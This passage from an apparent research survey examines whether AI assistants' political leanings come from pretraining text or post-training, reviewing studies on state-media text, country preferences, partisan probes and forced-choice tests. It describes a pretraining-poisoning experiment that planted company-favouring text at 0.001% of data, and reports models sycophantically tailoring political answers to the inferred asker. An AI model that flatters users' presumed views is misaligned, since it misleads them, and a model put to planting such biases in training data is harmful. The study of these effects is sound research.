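Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that correlation does not establish cause, and that Olmo 3 is the only model family they studied with data for every stage. Olmo 3's later pretraining data also includes instructions, so even its base model does not isolate the effect of ordinary pretraining text. And because the SFT data lean left by more than six to one, one would expect a left-leaning assistant whether the lean came from pretraining or from SFT.

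### Supreme Court cases

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, had more data points and a comparison with human opinion. They used 32 questions from US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, and a survey that asked at least 1,500 Americans each question. To measure a corpus's stance, they searched it for keywords and the parties' names, then had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each matching document supported the Court's decision. They then asked eight tuned models to choose a side, 30 times per case.

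The views of two early OLMo models correlated with those in Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.57 after SFT and 0.63 after further preference training. Neither model's views correlated significantly with those of the public, Democrats or Republicans. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply pick up the politics of liberal American raters, since such models should resemble Democrats. Llama 3 70B's views did correlate with those of Democrats, at 0.48, but they also correlated with a stand-in for its pretraining data, at 0.53, and the difference between the two correlations was not significant.

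A correlation of 0.63 accounts for about 40% of the variation between cases. Some of the rest must be noise, because Llama's ratings matched a human annotator's only fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.68) and several cases had fewer than 100 documents. A bigger problem is that GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed, also correlated significantly with Dolma. As with the eight policy issues, the large web corpora are so similar that a match with one of them does not identify the source of a model's opinions.

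Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation with the OLMo models' post-training data. This is only weak evidence for pretraining, because the SFT data had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the preference data for only 10. The models might also have learned a general lean from examples on other subjects. Because all eight models were tuned, the study can't show whether their base versions had the same opinions.

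### State media and planted preferences

To show that pretraining text causes a model's opinions, researchers have to change the text and see whether the opinions change too. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with Chinese state media in *State media control influences large language models*. They first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for long passages shared with articles that the government had scripted or circulated through an official study app. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of this material in place.

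The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on up to 64,000 documents of one kind: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random Chinese web text that excluded both. Every version then went through standard post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese prompts about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two kinds of text had the same effect, but weaker. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy.

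This is the strongest causal evidence that opinions from pretraining text can remain in an assistant after post-training. However, the post-training was in English and the effect was largest in Chinese, so post-training may have been unlikely to remove it. The new text also came at the end of pretraining, as it did for Feng and colleagues' models.

Commercial assistants behave as one would expect if state media had shaped their answers. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and English, human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that were not about China. Waight and colleagues also studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. Where the media were less free, the assistants' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable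 to the government, relative to their answers in English. This is a correlation, and cultural differences between languages could explain part of it. The audits date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, who co-wrote the study, has since found that newer models complete distinctive phrases from Chinese state media even more often. The newer models have evidently trained on such text, though this doesn't show how it affects their opinions.

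Some developers already act on the assumption that models absorb opinions from pretraining text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language text to keep out state propaganda. It argues that Russian law suppresses one side of the debate on subjects such as LGBT rights, so the text that remains on the web does not reflect what Russians think.

A second experiment supports the inheritance view less. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes from scratch, mixing in small amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

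Without the planted text, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the promoted company 52.5% of the time. This rose to 63.7% when planted text made up just 0.001% of its training data, and to 71.5% at 0.1%. All the models then went through the same SFT, which contained none of the planted text. The largest model's 19-point gap shrank to 2.6 points, less than 15% of the original effect. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect.

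If that trend continued, ordinary SFT would wipe out most such preferences in a large assistant. But the researchers tested base models in the same format as the planted text and tuned models in a chat format, so some of the preference may have been tied to the format. A liking for Citroën learned from 40 short examples may also be more fragile than a political lean learned from thousands of varied documents. The effect that Waight and colleagues produced survived post-training in a model ten times as large. However, a comparison of base and chat models' views of different countries, described in the next section, suggests that the lean appears only after pretraining.

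### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would be to train several models from scratch in the same way, on corpora that differ only in their political documents. One corpus would keep Dolma 3's surplus of left-leaning documents, another would have equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents, and a third would reverse the original ratio, with topics, sources and quality matched as closely as possible. By Ceron and colleagues' figures, equal numbers would require replacing less than 1% of Dolma 3's documents.

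The researchers would then give all the models identical post-training. They would also train copies of each model on versions of that post-training with different political leans, as in the experiments on swapping base models and tuning data described in a later section. At every stage, they would test the models by comparing the probabilities they assign to opposing statements and by letting them answer freely.

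If opinions come from pretraining, the base models should differ in ways that match their corpora, and they should still differ after identical post-training. If post-training creates the opinions, the tuned models should converge, and their views should follow the tuning data regardless of the corpus. The tuned models might also converge in their open-ended answers but differ again when they have to pick a side, which would suggest that post-training had mainly changed their manner of answering.

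Researchers could run small versions of this experiment with modest computing resources. Graf and colleagues trained each of their largest models in about nine hours on four multi-processor machines. But they found that larger models kept less of what pretraining had taught them, so a result from one small size might not hold for commercial assistants. Researchers could also repeat the experiment outside American politics, using the 118 million articles from state media in 136 countries collected for *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

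## The view that post-training creates the lean

A large corpus contains arguments for and against almost any policy, so a base model can continue a text in either direction. People who attribute the lean to post-training point out that developers use this stage to train the model to prefer some answers to others. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but nearly all of that text affects how the assistant replies, and the developer chooses the example answers, the raters and the guidelines. The leftward shift from base to tuned models in surveys fits this view, but many of those base models were hardly answering the questions. A better test would use a format in which base models reliably pick one of the options.

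### Taking sides in conflicts between countries

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, ran such a test on international politics, comparing the base and tuned versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three came from Western developers (Mistral from France, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 from the United States) and four from Chinese ones (Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4). The test used 79 short conflict scenarios with blanks for two countries. In one, a military aircraft from the first country enters the airspace of the second, which shoots it down and kills the crew. One side blames a navigation error and the other calls the intrusion deliberate. The researchers filled the blanks with 28 pairs of countries and ran the test in English, French and Chinese.

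The model had to choose, by letter, which country had acted more justifiably. Because models often favour a letter or the country they read about first, Bladon and Bent averaged the results over both orders of the countries. They also varied which country was the aggressor. Then they asked which country had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should pick China on the first question and the other country on the second. If it picks China both times, it is probably reacting to the wording or the position of the name. The main results use only the 31 scenarios in which the preference reversed between the two questions in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language.

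The score for favouring China is in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country)

The scores are log-odds, so zero means no preference and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In English, the base version of Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is odds of 0.86 to 1 and not significantly different from neutral. The tuned version scored +2.91, which is odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of China, or a probability of about 95%. The 3.06-point shift multiplied the odds by about 21.

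| Chinese model | Base | Tuned | Change | Tuned model's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 | 18 to 1 for China |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 | 1.1 to 1 against |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 | 1.2 to 1 for |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 | 2.1 to 1 against |

All three Western models moved away from China, by between 0.72 and 2.04 points. Six of the seven families, all except Yi, therefore shifted toward the developer's country or bloc, though for the Western models this means only that they favoured China less. The tuned Mistral model disfavoured France when prompted in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when prompted in French (+0.45). Among the Chinese models, only Qwen clearly ended up favouring China.

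Qwen is the hardest case for the inheritance view to explain. Bladon and Bent describe its pretraining text as mainly Chinese, yet the base model did not favour China. The tuned model did, but less strongly in Chinese (+1.92) than in English, whereas the state-media text that Waight and colleagues added to Llama 2 had its largest effect in Chinese.

Qwen also favoured China about as strongly in disputes over trade or airspace as in disputes over sovereignty or nuclear programmes. Its preference was much stronger against the United States (+4.34) than against Indonesia (+0.78). When the researchers invented countries, it preferred the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" to the English-sounding "Bretherland". Telling it to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its score from +3.09 to +1.37, which still left odds of about 4 to 1.

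### Doubts about the seven pairs

The count of six out of seven is not statistically significant. If each family were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would happen one time in eight (p = 0.125). A t-test, which also accounts for the size of the shifts, gives p = 0.032. But Qwen and Mistral contribute more than 60% of the total shift in the expected direction, and Mistral's scores are the least reliable. The score compares the probabilities of the two option letters, which in English together made up 0.04% of the total probability in Mistral's base version and 9% in its tuned version.

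The GLM 4 result is doubtful for another reason. Its base version already had strong preferences between countries, and tuning weakened them, whereas it strengthened them in the other six families. Bladon and Bent suspect that the released "base" model had already been trained on instructions. Without Mistral and GLM, four of the remaining five families moved in the expected direction, which is even weaker evidence of a pattern.

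The result for Yi depended on formatting. The tuned model often starts its answer with an opening bracket, so the researchers supplied the bracket and then read the probabilities of the letters. Before this correction, Yi appeared to have moved towards China.

A more basic problem is that a base model may have a preference that the test does not detect. All the base models except Mistral's gave nearly all their probability to the two letters, a larger share than in most of the survey comparisons. But a model that chose a letter without regard to the story would also score close to zero once the researchers averaged over both orders. Bladon and Bent accept that they cannot tell whether post-training creates a preference or makes an existing one measurable.

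Their figures are consistent with the second possibility in most families. GLM 4's base model leaned strongly against China and the other six leaned slightly against it. The tuned versions of Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Yi leaned further the same way, so in these four, post-training may only have strengthened a lean left by pretraining. Qwen's tuned model leaned in favor of China, which rules out that explanation unless the test misread the direction of the base model's lean. The case that post-training created a new preference therefore depends mainly on one model with 7 billion parameters.

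Even Qwen's preference shrank when Bladon and Bent asked each tuned model to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing. Qwen's score fell to +0.84, or odds of 2.3 to 1, but it chose China only about half the time because it tended to pick whichever country was labeled B. The scores of six of the seven models kept the same sign, so the direction of the preferences is better supported than their size.

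Larger and newer models may not side with their developer's country. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 American and 12 Chinese models for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, and swapped the nationalities of the user and the target. When the user wanted only to weaken the target, the odds of a refusal were 17% lower if the target was the United States or one of its allies than if it was China or one of its allies. The researchers expected the bias to follow the developer's country, but American and Chinese models were biased in the same direction. Refusing to help differs from assigning blame, and the differences in refusal rates were below two percentage points. The study also has no base models, so it tests the claim about developers' countries but not the effect of post-training.

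### How models from different regions describe political figures

A larger comparison does find differences between regions. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 tuned models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. The prompts, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", didn't ask for an opinion. The same model then read the description in a new conversation and rated how its writer probably felt about the person, from very negative to very positive. The researchers had tagged each figure with political positions, such as support for human rights or criticism of China, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

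Western models were relatively positive about figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while Chinese models were especially negative about figures who had criticised China. When the researchers compared American models in English with Chinese models in Chinese, the American models gave much more favourable ratings mainly to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures more than xAI's Grok did, and Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's model was. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports that Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said each effect may be fairly small.

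Buyl and colleagues argue that the language of the training text cannot explain all of this, and that developers' choices must also matter. But those choices include which texts to put in the pretraining corpus and how to tune the model. A Chinese developer might use more text from Chinese state media, hire Chinese raters, or do both, and the finished models would look much the same. Comparing developers therefore cannot by itself separate the effects of the corpus from those of post-training. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify the causes, since most developers disclose too little.

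Their results also show why favour towards countries and a left-right lean need separate measurements. The main dimension along which the ratings varied ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7% of the variation. A separate dimension, with criticism of China at one end, accounted for a further 11.3%. A model can be left-wing on domestic questions and still take either side in a dispute between China and Japan.

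*POW* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models give left-leaning and liberal answers by default, as Claude, Gemini and recent Llama models do. Bladon and Bent tested other versions of Qwen, but this result suggests that a model can favour China without having unusual views on domestic issues. The two leanings could also have different causes. Even if post-training gave Qwen its preference for China, its domestic lean could come from pretraining, since Olmo 3's base model already took the same side as its tuned versions on every domestic issue that Ceron and colleagues tested.

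### Do norms of harmlessness and honesty lean left?

Rival developers might produce the same domestic lean without intending it if they all train their models towards similar norms. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that such training makes the lean inevitable. Developers commonly aim for models that are helpful, harmless and honest. In practice, he says, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, harms that the left emphasises. He relies on moral foundations theory, which holds that liberals base moral judgments mainly on harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Developers' guidelines cover harm and fairness but do not tell models to honour authority or tradition.

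Hagendorff argues that honesty adds to the lean because it requires a model to follow the best evidence, which on climate change and vaccines contradicts claims that are more common on the far right. He concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that researchers who call this a defect are in effect arguing against alignment. Rettenberger, whose team found that models agreed most with left-wing parties on a German voting quiz, gives a milder explanation that doesn't depend on a theory of morality. He told Communications of the ACM that he had expected the result because developers train models to be uncontroversial and right-leaning views are often more contentious.

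Some evidence suggests that models are unusually concerned with harm. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, a 2026 comparison of 18 models with human survey respondents, found that the models gave more benevolent answers than people. However, only the larger models were more averse to harm than people, while small models were slightly less averse. If the norms alone produced the effect, it probably would not depend so much on size, unless developers also tune large models differently.

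The evidence on honesty is harder to interpret. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on facts alone would produce a lean. They trained reward models from Pythia base models of three sizes, using four datasets that pair true answers or statements with false ones, after removing the few political examples they found. They then used these reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

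Hagendorff cites this result as confirmation of his explanation, but the pattern across topics does not fit it well. Fulay and colleagues estimated that the preference for left-leaning statements was more than three times as large on labour unions as on climate change, although scientific consensus settles far more about the climate. On taxes and the death penalty, the right-leaning statements scored higher. Differences in style seemed to explain the result for one of the datasets, and the researchers leave the cause of the rest open. The base models could also have learned from their pretraining text to associate accurate writing with left-leaning writing. In that case, training on facts would bring out a lean the models already had from pretraining rather than create one.

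The best reply on harmlessness comes from research on people. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin et al., 2026) concludes from 12 studies, with more than 6,000 participants (University at Buffalo, 2026), that both sides base moral judgments on harm but disagree about who is vulnerable to it. Liberals tended to divide society into vulnerable and invulnerable groups, while conservatives saw vulnerability as more individual and more evenly spread. These assumptions usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than moral foundations did, and changing people's assumptions also changed their moral judgments.

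Womick and colleagues' finding weakens the claim that the lean is inevitable, although they did not study AI. An instruction to avoid harm does not specify whether a strict immigration policy harms migrants more than a lax one harms residents. The model's assumption about that could come from the guidelines, the raters or the pretraining text. A developer could train a model to avoid harm just as strongly but with a different view of who needs protection, and its politics might then differ. Hagendorff could answer that developers' actual guidelines do single out the groups that liberals consider vulnerable. That may well be true, but the lean would then result from how companies currently define harm, which they could change.

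The reply does not weaken his point about honesty. A truthful model will still contradict false claims about vaccines, whichever party's supporters believe them. But being honest does not settle how high taxes should be or whether abortion should be legal, and much of the evidence for a left lean comes from questions like these. The lean also does not seem to be fixed. Harrison (2025) reports that Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors found that a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral. This is evidence that the lean is not inevitable only if the more neutral answers are as truthful and harmless as the originals.

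## The view that post-training changes the manner of answering

If a small change to a prompt can make many assistants answer more neutrally, the political lean measured by a test may depend on whether the test lets the model avoid taking a side. On this third account, post-training teaches a model to set out the arguments on both sides but leaves the political associations from pretraining largely in place. The model gives a balanced answer to an open question, but it can't do so on a questionnaire that offers only "agree" and "disagree", so its answers there show a lean that users may seldom see.

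This view applies the superficial alignment hypothesis to political opinions. According to that hypothesis, a model learns nearly everything in pretraining, and post-training mostly makes it more likely to write in ways that suit an assistant.

### From one-sided to balanced answers

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested the hypothesis on 434 contested yes-or-no questions. They drew five answers per question from the smallest Llama 2 base model and its chat version, and GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model mostly gave both sides. The chat model's answers also varied less from one to the next and were about eleven times as long.

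The base model answered in a manner closer to the chat model's, without further training, when the prompt contained three sample questions with answers and some general instructions. Those instructions told the model to give socially responsible answers and allowed it to decline controversial topics, so part of the change was the model doing as instructed. Still, the base model could evidently write this way already. Lake and colleagues did not measure whether the answers that took a side leaned left or right.

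In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) found a similar change with political material. They showed models social media posts by politicians and asked, in five wordings, whether the model supported or opposed the position, with "neutral" and "not sure" as further options. They measured how often the five answers agreed.

| Model | Neutral answers, base | Neutral answers, tuned | Agreement, base | Agreement, tuned | Agreement without neutral and "not sure", base | Agreement without neutral and "not sure", tuned |
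|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% | 56.9% | 61.7% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% | 60.8% | 49.5% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% | 56.5% | 54.2% | 63.0% | 70.3% |

Tuning made Gemma look much less consistent, but the drop disappears when neutral and "not sure" answers are excluded. The tuned model switched more often between taking a side and staying neutral, but not between support and opposition. This fits a change in the manner of answering, although consistency doesn't measure which side a model takes. The tuned models chose "neutral" in fewer than a quarter of their answers, even though it was always available.

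### A partisan direction inside Llama 3.1

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked for the political associations inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, that represents the text so far. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

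partisan score = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆

Here h is the hidden state and w the weights. Tam took the hidden states from the tuned model and fitted the weights to 190,491 tweets by members of Congress so that the score would predict the author's party, positive for Republicans and negative for Democrats. At layer 18, the probe scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 93.5% of the time. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), an earlier paper on the same probe, reports that the model named the right party for only 64.4% of the tweets when asked outright. The two percentages measure different things, but the model's hidden states seem to contain more partisan information than its answers do.

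Tam then gave 84 unfinished sentences to both the base and tuned models and scored the models' hidden states at layer 18. The sentences covered contested policies, history, science and everyday matters such as how to cook a steak.

| Text | Range of scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 prompts, base model | 1.753 (−0.500 to 1.253) | 0.101 | 0.235 |
| 84 prompts, tuned model | about 0.40 (−0.011 to 0.388) | 0.169 | 0.07 |
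| Democratic tweets, tuned model | not given | −0.086 | 0.073 |
| Republican tweets, tuned model | not given | 0.080 | 0.097 |

Post-training also changed the text the model generated. Given the opening "Abortion access in America should be", the base model described access as a right and criticised the lack of providers in most counties. The tuned model described the subject as complex and sensitive and began listing arguments for and against. The base model's completions did not always favour the left, and one described Medicare for All as a disaster.

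Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the partisan associations from the model's writing without removing them. The underlying direction can still influence what the tuned model writes.

In a further analysis, Tam split the hidden states into thousands of simpler features and identified five with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some of the prompts activated these features in the base model, but none did in the tuned one. The feature that contributed most to the tuned model's scores responded to numbered points, cited statistics and formal wording. Of the 20 tweets that activated it most, 18 were by Republicans, so Tam attributes the tuned model's slightly "Republican" average to style.

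### What the probe can and cannot measure

Tam warns that the base model's scores do not indicate Republican or Democratic leanings, because the probe was trained on the tuned model. The fall in spread from 1.753 to 0.40 is therefore measured along a direction whose political meaning is known only for the tuned model. A probe trained on the base model would show whether the same partisan direction existed before post-training.

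Even in the tuned model, the score is a doubtful measure of politics outside tweets. The 84 prompts average 0.169, about twice the average for Republican tweets, although they include requests for cooking advice and the answers were balanced. If style can raise the score that much, a narrower spread may only mean that the tuned model answers all prompts in a more uniform style. That would support the view that post-training changes the manner of answering, but it would not show that post-training narrowed the range of partisan content.

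The prompt format could also have narrowed the spread. The tuned model often started a new sentence instead of finishing the one it was given, as a model does when the prompt arrives as a user's message. Chat formatting adds the same tokens to the end of every message. If Tam read the hidden state at one of those tokens, the scores would tend to be more alike for that reason alone. The paper doesn't say which token's hidden state Tam read.

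The claim that the partisan structure is "intact" also fits poorly with the feature analysis. On an average prompt, only about 28% of the active features were the same in both models, so post-training changed a good deal inside the model as well as its writing. These results all come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and Tam accepts that other models and training methods may behave differently.

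The study does establish that a model can write balanced prose while its hidden states still separate the two parties' language well. Balanced prose also isn't always neutral. The tuned model described federal diversity programmes by what they "are designed to promote", as their supporters would.

### Forced and free answers

Tam uses the balanced manner to explain why earlier studies found a left lean. Most of those studies made the model agree or disagree with a statement, and the answers it gave when it could not hedge may have happened to match progressive positions.

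*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) had already shown how much models' answers depend on pressure to pick an option. Of 12 studies that gave models the Political Compass Test, ten used prompts meant to make the model choose. Röttger and colleagues tested ten tuned models without that instruction. The highest rate at which any model picked an option was 75.8% of the statements, while four models never picked one and another did so only once. In a sample of 100 answers without a valid choice, 95 said that the model had no opinions and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

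GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model then had to write short pieces, such as blog posts, that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in prose, and Mistral did the same on 23. On economic statements, about two thirds of GPT-3.5's changes and 70% of Mistral's were from a left-wing position to a right-wing one. Multiple choice therefore exaggerated these two models' economic lean to the left.

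But no statement moved from disagreement to agreement, so the models may just disagree more when they write prose. A left-leaning model will mostly have agreed with left-wing economic statements, so switching to disagreement on those makes it look more right-wing. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten wordings of the multiple-choice prompt, although they moved within it by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Röttger and colleagues tested no base models, so their results concern the effect of the format, not of post-training.

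Tam's explanation accounts better for why free answers show no lean than for why forced answers lean left. If nothing political lay behind the forced answers, we would not expect them to lean left across different questionnaires. The lean also doesn't always disappear when a model can hedge. Faulborn and colleagues found it in written answers that could be neutral. In Osman and colleagues' study of American politicians, which also allowed neutral answers, most of the tuned models favoured posts by Democrats over posts by Republicans. However, Osman and colleagues counted only posts on which a model's stance was consistent across several kinds of prompt, which filters out many of the hedged answers.

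### Who appears to be asking

A model that has to choose an answer may still adapt it to the person who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this on six tuned models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the 500 Pew questions that divided Democrats and Republicans most, and changed only an opening line such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". On 30 of the questions, they also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear.

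| Stated identity of the asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across models) | Model said the asker wanted the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When users didn't state an identity, the models responded much as they did to a progressive. Asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual lean is real but partly reflects sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

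Törnberg and Schimmel provide strong evidence that the asker's identity affects the answers, but it is less clear how much of the default lean comes from the model's inference about who is asking. A model that leans left for other reasons might also predict that people want left-leaning answers. When the asker was presented as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student, the answers shifted by at most 0.035, compared with a rightward shift of 0.47 when the asker was presented as a conservative. The default lean therefore does not depend on the model treating the asker as an academic.

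The opening line "As a conservative Republican" might also work as an instruction to answer like one, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. They reply that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right, whereas a model with fixed views should shift little. This is weak evidence, because there are only six models, and models that start in different places and end up close together will show the same pattern whatever made them move.

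All six models were tuned, so the experiment cannot show whether post-training created this responsiveness. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how post-training could increase it. If the answers that earn high rewards agree with the user unusually often, training on those rewards produces more agreement. But a base model may also adapt to the asker, since text that opens in a conservative voice usually continues in one. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in pretrained models, but a later test of OpenAI's base models did not reproduce the finding.

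### Separating a changed manner from a changed opinion

To tell a change in manner from a change in opinion, researchers need to measure how often a model takes a side separately from which side it takes. Suppose a base model supports a carbon tax in 45 of 100 open-ended answers, opposes it in 35 and stays neutral in 20. Of the answers that take a side, 56% support the tax. If the tuned model supports it in 18, opposes it in 14 and stays neutral in 68, that share is still 56%, and only the manner has changed. If it instead supports the tax in 28, opposes it in 4 and stays neutral in 68, the share is 88%, and the opinion has changed as well.

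Free answers alone could mislead, because a model might hedge mainly on the questions where it would otherwise have opposed the tax. Researchers should therefore also test both models without a neutral option. If post-training changed only the manner of answering, both models should give the same forced answers.

Two of the comparisons described earlier did not let the models hedge. Haller and colleagues allowed only "yes" or "no", and Bladon and Bent allowed only a choice between two countries. Post-training still made Llama 3.1's answers on parenting and Qwen 2.5's answers on China far more one-sided, so hedging cannot explain the change. Either post-training changed the opinion, or the tests missed a leaning in the base models like the one Olmo 3's base model showed.

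The sample answers that Lake and colleagues used suggest a way to test whether post-training added the tuned model's political lean. A researcher could show a base model several answers on non-political subjects, written in an assistant's style, and then ask it the political questions. If the base model leaned as the tuned model does, the lean must have been there before post-training. If it answered reliably and showed no lean, post-training must have added one.

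Indirect tests are another check, because a model that has only learned what to say about a subject may behave differently when the subject is less obvious. Weeber and colleagues asked models to act as landlords and rate applicants for a viewing on a five-point scale. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated trans applicants about 0.2 points below men, and the tuned version rated them 0.05 points above. They also asked questions that could not be answered from the information given and recorded how often a model chose a stereotyped answer. Llama 3.1 70B's overall bias score was 6.1 both before and after tuning, where 0 means no preference, although its score for gender identity fell from 2.6 to 1.4. That looks more like a change of manner than of underlying associations. The other models did not show the same pattern. The overall score rose in the smaller Llama and in Mistral, and fell in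 both Qwen pairs. Some of the rises may only mean that the base models were answering at random, which also produces a score near zero.

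## Which training stage and which data move opinions

A released assistant differs from its base model in everything the developer did after pretraining, so comparing the two cannot show which stage or which data changed an answer. Researchers who run the training themselves can save copies of the model along the way and test each one to see when an opinion moves. They can also train two base models on each other's tuning data and check whether the results resemble models with the same base or models with the same data. A third method is to keep the training questions fixed and vary only how many of the answers come from each political side.

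### Swapping tuning data between base models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used the swap to study cognitive biases rather than political opinions. One of these biases is anchoring, which a model shows if it chooses a higher budget share when the prompt first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%.

Researchers tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each combination with three random seeds and scored the 12 resulting models on 32 biases. They then tested whether the scores were more alike among models with the same base or among models with the same tuning data. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. It was 0.104 for groups with the same base, 0.028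 for groups with the same tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had tuned on shared datasets also grouped more by base than by tuning data.

The base model therefore mattered more, but a score of 0.104 means that even these groups overlapped a good deal. T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture, so some of the base model's influence may not come from its pretraining text. Opinions could also behave differently from anchoring, because general instruction data seldom deal with anchoring, whereas chat transcripts can include direct answers about abortion or immigration.

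### How supervised fine-tuning changes stance

Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tracked political stance during training by testing saved copies on their 550 questions about 11 topics. They compared two public datasets for SFT. They used about 256,000 English examples from WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5. Alpaca is smaller, with about 47,000 examples that text-davinci-003 generated from 175 human-written ones. Text-davinci-003 is also the model with the clearest liberal lean on OpinionQA.

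Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. Nearly all of that shift occurred in the first 9% of the training steps, or roughly 70,000 conversations. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

Both results match the stance of the training answers. Among the examples that resembled the test questions, GPT-4o classified 72.3% of WildChat's as neutral and 67% of Alpaca's as supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals and the rest were balanced discussions. The Llama model had largely learned GPT-3.5's pattern of declining to answer. The WildChat result fits the view that post-training changes how a model answers, but the Alpaca result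 shows that other data can move the same base model towards one side.

Alpaca may make models more agreeable rather than change their politics, though. "Support" means support for whatever the topic is, including the death penalty and religion as well as immigration and abortion, and a model that has learned to be agreeable would become more supportive of all of them. Bhatia and colleagues link Alpaca's skew to earlier findings that machine-written training data tend to be too agreeable.

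### Why ordinary preference data change stance less

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the tuned models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs of answers from each. They compared DPO with PPO, a standard RLHF method, and with SimPO, a variant of DPO that does not use the starting model as a reference.

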